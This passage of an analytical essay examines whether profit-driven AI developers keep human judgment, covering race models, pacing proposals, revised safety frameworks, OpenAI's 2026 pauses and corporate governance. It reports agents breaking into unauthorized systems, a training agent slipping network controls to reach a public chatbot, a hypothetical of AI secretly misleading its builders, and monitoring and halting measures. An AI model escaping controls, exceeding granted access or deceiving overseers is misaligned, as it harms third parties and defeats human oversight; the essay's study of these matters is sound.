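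The finding in the title came from a later, exploratory analysis, and it is weak. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and about a fifth in another (p = 0.113). Only the first result is significant by the usual standard, and only barely. Being ahead did not have this effect on players who had just chosen Unsafe.

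A stronger result was that players copied each other. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, the odds that this player would choose Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe as they were if the opponent had also chosen Safe. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where each company does what it expects the other to do. It doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, since both choices depended on everything that had happened in the game so far.

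Such a game can show that ordinary people take more risks when a rival does, even without shareholders or sales targets. It can't show how much competition adds to their risk-taking, because every participant had a rival. It also left out harm to others, the feature that matters most for frontier AI, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The players were also individuals who spent a few minutes on a game, whereas a company has lawyers, a board and employees who may object to a risk, as well as investors who may not.

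Researchers can't get around this by having AI systems play the companies. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) put seven language models through the same race and found that they responded quite differently to risk and to their opponents. Some could recite the rules but made mistakes tracking the state of the game or working out the payoffs.

### The call to pace the frontier

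In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, argued for the third premise. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. He called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development so that safety work can keep up.

Amodei opposed a slowdown in 2023 because he thought there was little to learn from the models of the time. He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He estimated that a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

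The plan's three steps follow the logic of the models quite closely. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's, so that others could trust the company's promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Finally, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking the first step by itself, but not to slowing down by itself.

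According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced their support. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had already issued a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Competitors rarely ask for limits on their own industry. These requests suggest that they feel trapped in a race they would rather not run, but they might also hope to keep newcomers out.

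Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that there is a race to the bottom but points out that Amodei's company is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all. In Allyn (2026), *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, critics say that a slowdown could entrench the leading developers just as others are trying to catch up.

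This is called regulatory capture, the bending of a regulator or its rules to serve the firms it regulates. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made the charge before the pacing essay appeared, comparing it to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that cheap generic drugs never reach the market. According to an August report in Fortune (2026), Amodei answered that it depends on what the regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that put frontier companies at a disadvantage.

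Whether a rule that slows development protects the leading developer depends on the rule's terms. If the leader is a year ahead of a rival and the rule makes both work at half speed, the rival needs two years to reach the point where the leader is today, so the rule protects the leader. If the rule applies only at the frontier, the leader has to wait there until safety catches up, while the rival can keep working at full speed and draw level. Restraint takes this second form in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader gives up its lead. But Amodei promises in his essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which sounds more like the first.

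A slowdown by agreement may also be illegal. Competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and American specialists cited in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) fear that a joint slowdown would be such an agreement. It would be in Gan's model, where the common rule is the pace that three companies would choose if they acted together to earn as much as possible. The developers propose an exemption from the law, a solution that *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls a ruse.

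Gan suggests that the law could distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Companies that meet to discuss the pace of research could easily discuss prices as well. A limit set by a government would avoid this problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

Amodei also thinks that competition can make developers more careful. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that after a few of them mention a practice, those companies become much more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top".

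This is one executive's account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible, since developers compete hard for researchers. It should work best for practices that job candidates can see, such as publishing safety research. Candidates can't easily compare how carefully two companies supervise their unreleased models. Amodei himself doesn't think this mechanism is enough, since he also calls for laws with speed limits in the November essay.

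### Whether racing is in a developer's interest

Developers often defend speed by saying that someone else will build the technology if they don't. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this argument in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), though they write mainly about powerful countries. They argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly whatever people can, raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes safety research less likely to succeed. Winning may also be worth less than the racers think, because the winner might not be able to dominate the losers. They conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, since cooperation would bring most of the benefits at a much lower risk.

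In Gan's scenario, a developer's expected payoff is more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race, because a 94 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe easily makes up for the wait. Racing would be foolish if the developers could choose between everyone racing and everyone holding back.

But no single developer can make that choice. By the same formulas, a developer that slows down alone ends up with about a fifth less than if it had kept racing. Slowing down lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent, which benefits it as much as anyone, but its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent. Racing can therefore be each developer's best option even when it leaves all of them worse off.

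Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can reply that if the danger is above Fudenberg and Koh's upper cutoff, a developer does better to hold back for a while even if its rival won't. They can also reply that a developer isn't acting alone if its restraint leads others to hold back. Both replies depend on how dangerous the technology is and how rivals would respond. Developers dispute these facts, and a chief executive who thinks the risk is small will race and see nothing wrong with it.

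A developer may also misjudge how much a lead is worth. If customers can switch to a better model in an afternoon, a six-month lead may be worth very little. In Gan's model, halving the advantage of a head start lowers the racing developers' risk from 75 to 49 percent, about the same reduction as the best common rule could achieve with a one-year delay.

### Profit and rivalry

In these models, the pressure on developers comes from rivalry for something only one side can have, and profit plays a smaller part than one might expect. Armstrong and colleagues' race involves no money, only teams that don't want each other to win. In Gan's model, a company without rivals would go as slowly as the common rule demands, however much it cared about profit, because it would have nobody to beat and a great deal to lose.

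Gan's account is slightly too favorable to profit. It leaves out the money that developers earn from customers along the way, and a company that needs revenue to repay its investors may hurry even without a rival. A monopoly would also ignore harm to everyone but its owners. The prize in Gan's model is commercial, and a developer that wanted only to publish good research might not care who came first, although scientists have also raced for credit.

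States compete too. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, whose enmity may well be greater than that between two companies in San Francisco. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A country that shares Amodei's confidence and fears its rival has good reason to hurry.

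A government might still race more carefully than a company, because a catastrophe would kill its own citizens and not just ruin its investors. The second row of Gan's table gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Developers that count the full danger of their own research but still want to win run a 33 percent risk, compared with 75 percent in the ordinary race and 6 percent under a common rule. This is only an analogy, since Gan's developers count the danger to their companies and a government might want to win even more than they do.

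The third premise is therefore true only when care slows development, arriving early matters, and rivals cannot see or respond to each other's shortcuts. Those conditions can hold for any builder with a rival, whether or not it works for profit. But a government can impose the same speed limit on all the companies in its country. Two states have no such authority above them, so they would have to keep an agreement by monitoring each other.

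## What AI developers have done under commercial pressure

Nobody can run an experiment comparing an AI developer that works for profit with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. The nearest substitute is to look at what developers have done when care would have meant a delay, less money or a worse model. If the argument about profit is right, we would expect them to have cut human judgment mainly where its absence would hurt strangers, and to have seldom slowed down unless someone forced them to.

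### Shorter safety tests

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. By April 2025 it was giving some testers less than a week with its newest models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which draws on a Financial Times investigation. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary of the investigation, reports that it drew on eight sources and that the tests had also become less thorough.

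The best explanation other than profit is that testing had become faster. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had automated some of its tests, and a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. Testers also knew far more about language models in 2025 than when GPT-4 was new.

Automation can't replace everything that happened in those six months, though. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Automated tests cover only the abilities that somebody has already thought of, and people need time to find the others by trying things out.

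OpenAI's motive for shortening its safety tests is harder to establish than the fact that it did so. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) presents the cuts as part of a race, but this is a journalist's interpretation, not an admission by OpenAI. Safety testers would probably like more time whoever owned the company. Still, OpenAI didn't dispute that the tests had become shorter, and it is hard to see why a developer without rivals would allow only days for them.

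### Meta's risk reviews

For years, changes to Instagram and WhatsApp went to human reviewers, who considered whether they might invade people's privacy, harm children or spread falsehoods. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90 percent of these reviews. A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has done so. Human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether a project needs it.

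Reviewers at Meta used to be able to stop a launch, but much of that power now belongs to engineers whose managers judge them partly on how quickly they launch products. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking that missed significant risks.

Meta's explanation is that most reviews are routine. It said it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. This is close to what Moehring recommended after the study of radiologists. If Meta kept all its reviewers and gave them a tenth of the projects, they could spend ten times as long on each.

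But the documents show that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and of risks to young people, which aren't obviously low-risk. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was eliminating jobs in its risk organization because of automation. So Meta used automation at least partly to cut costs, rather than to give hard cases closer attention.

Users in the European Union may have kept more protection, because decisions about their data and products stay with Meta's Irish headquarters and EU law requires closer policing of online platforms. Meta has the same interest in profit in Europe and the United States, which suggests that the law made the difference. The American rules helped less. A 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission has required Meta to review products for privacy, but it didn't stop the company from automating most reviews.

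These reviews covered features of social media apps, not frontier models. They show how one developer treats human checking when it slows down a product, but a company might be more careful with a model that could help someone build a weapon.

### Staff who left

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on keeping very capable AI systems under control, resigned in May 2024. He had disagreed with the company's leaders about safety, which he said had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. OpenAI had publicly promised his team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received close to that much.

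Teams in every laboratory compete for equipment, so a head of safety research at a university might have lost the same argument. Leike's next job also counts against blaming profit alone, because he joined Anthropic, another company that sells AI. He evidently thought one such company could be more careful than another.

In 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stopped leading OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks. He stayed at the company and said he was going back to building things, so this is weak evidence of a protest. A former employee told Obsolete, a newsletter that covered the change, "I could never really tell what we had promised." This is more worrying, because employees can't hold a company to its promises without knowing what they are.

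Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't accuse the company of breaking any particular commitment. The same week, the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig argued in a New York Times essay that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit what people confide to the chatbot. This is the most direct complaint about profit, though it concerns the treatment of users more than the control of dangerous models.

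By September 2026, more employees had resigned and former researchers' warnings had spread widely online. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes this as part of the background to OpenAI's interest in slowing down. Departing employees had inside knowledge, and many gave up well-paid jobs, so their objections deserve some weight. But nobody reports it when an employee thinks the company is careful enough and stays.

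### Promises that developers rewrote

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared these frameworks with risk management in other dangerous industries. California's law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but it also lets them change the wording if they publish the change and give a reason. A developer can therefore lower the standard that the state will hold it to.

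OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if its rating after safeguards were added, called the "post-mitigation score", was medium or below. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may release a highly capable model once the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's top leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

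This change in wording mattered in 2026, when OpenAI concluded that its new model Astra had reached the critical level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with extra safeguards. The 2023 rule would have required those safeguards to lower the risk by two levels, from critical to medium. They may have done so, but the 2025 rule only required OpenAI to decide that they were sufficient.

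A fair defense of the new wording is that the old ratings were less precise than they looked. Someone always had to judge whether a risk was "medium", and the new wording makes that clearer. Another change is harder to defend this way. When OpenAI announced the 2025 version, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The 2023 version had no such clause.

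OpenAI attached conditions to loosening its rules. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly admit that it was loosening them, and make sure that this didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also remain more protective than the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 60 percent, OpenAI could drop to 61 percent and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

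Anthropic made a similar change in stages. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. It would loosen this commitment only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. In a footnote added in the October 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It said it would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

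In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop even if its competitors didn't (Billy Perrigo, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Time, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic left open a delay if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. By September both conditions arguably held, given Karpf's account of the race and Amodei's warnings, but Anthropic still hadn't committed to slowing down alone.

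The best explanation other than profit is that pausing alone may achieve nothing. If people can already get a dangerous capability from a rival, withholding it prevents little harm, and the careful developer loses its influence over everyone else. A nonprofit could make the same argument. But every developer can make it, and when one loosens its restrictions, the others have a reason to do the same.

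Some revisions may have nothing to do with rivals. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The company said it would deal with these through its rules for users instead. The choice is debatable, but it could be an ordinary change of mind about which risks are catastrophic.

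The companies state their motive in the clauses about competitors. ARI goes further and accuses all three leading developers of walking back or working around their safety commitments in the past two years. The wording of the clauses supports this for OpenAI and Anthropic. It is the best public evidence that a developer can't reliably bind itself, although it points to rivalry more than to profit.

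### Research done by AI

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. It also quotes Google's report that AI was generating over a quarter of its new code. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026).

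In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own models to rate how much of the work AI led.

Google DeepMind gave a more cautious picture. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The other 12 percent isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26 percent, because the first figure counts code changes and the second estimates who led the research. The 88 percent figure is also weak evidence of how carefully people checked the changes, since "steer" covers everything from typing a one-sentence instruction and approving the result to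 spending a day debating the design with the agent.

Engineers who let AI write their code can still exercise judgment by reviewing all of it, but this gets difficult as the volume grows. By Anthropic's figures, the code contributed per engineer each day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. For an engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, that increase would mean more than 4,500 lines a day. Reading them all at 300 lines an hour, a reasonable speed for careful review, would take more than 15 hours.

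Engineers therefore can't be reading most of this code closely, unless much of it is repetitive or disposable. They now use their judgment to decide what the agents should build, which tests the code must pass and which results look suspicious. This is probably fine for most software, because a failed test reveals a mistake quickly. It is less reassuring for experiments on whether a model is safe, where a bad method can give a plausible answer, as it did with the fruit flies.

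Profit is one reason developers are giving engineers' work to AI agents, since an agent costs less than an engineer. Another is that AI makes new kinds of research possible, which would appeal to a university just as much. Developers could show whether they have kept enough human judgment by planting errors in the agents' work and publishing how many their staff catch. The percentages they publish now measure only how much of the work AI does.

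Stix and colleagues worry most about AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals while helping to build their successors. People at a developer could then be reading reports and approving plans based on the work of a system that was misleading them. They describe this as a scenario and report no actual case. They also note that the public knows little about how developers use AI internally.

### OpenAI's pauses

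OpenAI slowed its own work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

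| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet |
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might have critical hacking ability, and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
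| September 20 to October 1 | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| September 28 | Announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" |

These decisions count against the simple argument that a company working for profit never gives up speed for safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the August slowdown might be the first public example of a developer delaying a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's own framework required the delay, so a voluntary promise had some effect.

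The September pause followed a small incident. During a training task, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", OpenAI said, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused the other work while it tested the repair.

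OpenAI may also have paused training out of self-interest. Agents that escape a test environment threaten the company's own systems as well as other people's, so its interest here is largely the same as the public's. The US government had asked OpenAI in June to hold back another model, and the company may have expected more such requests if it looked careless. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan to save capacity. Pausing training can free chips for paying customers, though nothing shows that OpenAI paused for this reason.

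The delays were also short. OpenAI had launched Astra by September 11, five weeks after the August announcement. In Gan's model, falling 11 days behind lowers a developer's odds against each rival by only about 3 percent. So the pauses show that OpenAI would accept a modest setback for the sake of caution, but not that it would accept losing its position.

OpenAI also admitted that before the summer it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every training run in which models used tools. It now estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, which is a substantial expense for a safeguard that customers never see.

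Most of this money pays for AI to check AI. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. People get involved when the system raises a serious alert. Under the August rules, they had 30 minutes to establish that such an alert was false before they were expected to pause the work. In the September incident, the monitoring system detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. If this was a top-priority alert, the staff took far longer than the rules allowed.

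OpenAI responded by relying more on people to decide whether a run should start and less on them to stop it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, calls for structured safety documentation, or a safety case, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Several senior managers would review it, each with a veto, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would stop automatically.

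OpenAI's later rules, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), divide a model's life into research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. Moving to internal use gives the model access to the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it automatically halts work if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

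This looks more like moving human judgment than discarding it. OpenAI points out that training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually, so a person watching for an escape would usually be too slow. A manager with a veto, a written case to study and a personal stake in the result comes much closer to meeting the four conditions for human judgment. But the launch schedule determines whether the manager has enough time, and everyone with a veto works for OpenAI.

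### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some capability to make its model safer. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

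The people who benefit are mostly strangers whose computers the model might otherwise have helped to attack, so a company that cared only about its customers would have had little reason to do this. The choice also suits a model with open weights, because a user can easily remove a rule against answering but has to retrain the model to restore missing knowledge.

Moonshot's choice is a real counterexample, but the company probably gave up little and may have had other reasons. Few customers choose a general-purpose model for its hacking ability, so the lower score probably cost few sales. A Chinese company that wants foreign users also gains from looking responsible, especially after American agencies accused it of copying US models. And a model that scores 81 percent is still good at hacking.

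### What outsiders get to see

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had done things nobody authorized, including breaking into other organizations' computers. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic found its incidents months after they happened, when it reviewed its records following OpenAI's announcement.

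Freedman runs an organization that promotes independent verification, so he has an interest in this conclusion. The conclusion is also slightly too strong, since a victim can report an attack too, and the company that OpenAI's agents attacked had noticed suspicious activity itself. But the organizations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered months earlier hadn't raised any public alarm, and a developer that never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose.

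Employees are the other main source of information, and companies can discourage them from talking. In May 2024 Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign, although by his account the shares made up at least 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after the report, but the number of people who had signed and kept quiet is unknown.

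Under OpenAI's newer disclosure policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the internal safety group settles disagreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes another step, begun in November 2026, of letting outside assessors work inside the company. These steps should reveal more about OpenAI, which already accounts for much of the public record. A developer that publishes little and whose employees never talk to reporters would look better than OpenAI in this record, whether or not it was more careful.

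Public information can make a developer look more or less careful than it is, because companies tend to announce their careful decisions and employees tend to leak the careless ones. If a developer made 50 careful decisions and 50 careless ones, announced half of the careful ones, and had a tenth of the careless ones leaked, outsiders would hear of 25 careful decisions and 5 careless ones and conclude that it was careful 83 percent of the time. If it announced a tenth and employees leaked half, those counts would be reversed and outsiders would put the figure at 17 percent.

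## Whether nonprofits, governments or joint projects would keep more human judgment

OpenAI and Anthropic could rewrite their safety promises because the promises were their own policies. Founders who want to bind a company more tightly can give away some of their control, so that keeping a promise no longer depends on the next chief executive. If that works, a for-profit company can reliably bind itself to keep human judgment, and the fourth premise is false.

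### Three ways to bind a company

A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn money, but it can't pay out profits, and its directors must use its assets for a stated purpose. The state's attorney general enforces this. Members of the public usually can't sue, even when that purpose is to benefit everyone, so enforcement depends heavily on how much time and interest one official has.

A public benefit corporation has shareholders, but its directors must balance those shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they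 thought he was the wrong person to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered whether he was the right person to run it.

This form protects directors who want to be careful, but it does little to compel the others. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance. In a listed company, they need to hold 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A court will accept any informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest, unless nobody of sound judgment would have made it. Outsiders whom the company puts at risk cannot bring such a suit, although they can still sue for damage they suffer.

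A purpose trust holds property to serve a goal. In an ordinary trust, a trustee holds property for particular people, such as orphaned children, who can go to court if the trustee misuses it. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, so its founding document has to name somebody else who may enforce it. If the property is a special share that elects directors, the trustees can influence a company without having any claim on its profits.

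Nonprofit, government or joint control doesn't require a developer to give its reviewers enough time or to test them with planted errors. It determines who chooses the decision makers and whose interests they must consider, which may or may not lead to more careful decisions.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Donors gave it about $130 million in all, which wouldn't pay for one training run of 10^26 operations at the prices worked out earlier. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary.

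A cap on investors' returns reduces the reward for finishing first, so in principle it should make a developer more patient. But a cap this high starts to matter only after the company has become enormously successful, so an investor hoping to turn $10 million into $500 million has almost as much reason to hurry as one with no cap.

On November 17, 2023, the board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. It didn't need the investors' permission. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back four days after the dismissal and that most of the directors responsible left the board.

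The directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because they thought OpenAI's technology was unsafe, according to a later independent review. The case still shows that a board's legal authority can have little effect when the people who make a company valuable are able to leave. One of the four conditions for human judgment is that a refusal takes effect, and the directors' refusal did not. Money was part of the reason, because employees expected to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Loyalty to Altman and anger at a board that had barely explained itself probably mattered too.

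In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and dropped the cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the shares. Under an earlier plan it would have mainly handed out charitable grants, with little control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have gone to court to block the conversion, set conditions for letting it proceed:

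- The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation, can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own standards.

The second condition goes further than the requirements for an ordinary public benefit corporation, because it rules out considering profit in the decisions that matter most here. But many people sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. So does the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and may attend the company's board meetings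 but not vote. In ordinary cases, Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

OpenAI is therefore more tightly bound than a company that has only made promises. But it accepted these conditions from two states that had power over it because it started as a charity. A developer founded as an ordinary company would have had no reason to negotiate with them.

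### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic voluntarily constrained itself through its corporate structure. It is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it announced a purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to help choose its directors. It had to explain this arrangement to investors before selling shares to the public in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders together hold a separate share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

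Anthropic's seven founders have far more voting power than their stake in the company would give them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares and that another block of 846.8 million is about 5 percent of the company, which implies that the seven together own about a tenth. Investors can't outvote the founders even if they buy every share available to them, which protects the company from shareholders who want faster profits. If most of the founders can't agree, their special share follows the public's votes, and it disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

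The trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders elect the other three, but the trust does not fully control one of its four seats. If it tries to fill that seat, or to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the choice to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The trust would then be sure of only three seats, the same as the founders, and Anthropic's employees would decide the seventh. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* points out that Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, is on the nominating committee.

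This is presumably what Mowshowitz (2026) means in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by saying that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. Letting employees decide is defensible, because they understand the technology better than outside trustees and might object if the trust itself went wrong. But they also own shares, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, so they have a financial stake in the decision.

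The trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board, but in late October one of its four seats was empty and it had chosen only three of the six serving directors. Under the rules in force earlier that month, the chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

Outsiders will find it hard to enforce the trust. Rohan Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that to enforce it, shareholders must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep them until the lawsuit ends. At the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, a tenth of the whole company would cost $150 billion. Nonvoting shares don't count, which lowers the price, but even a group of investors would probably need tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but it is supposed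 to bind them.

The trust's authority over particular models is narrow. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trust has no role in daily management or in setting strategy. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another executive decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The trust and the board must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals create much of the danger anyway. This exception is well chosen, because that is the argument a racing developer is most likely to misuse. But Anthropic can rewrite the policy, and the trustees still have to recognize a bad argument. The four in office are a global health executive, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good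 governance body but not an AI safety body.

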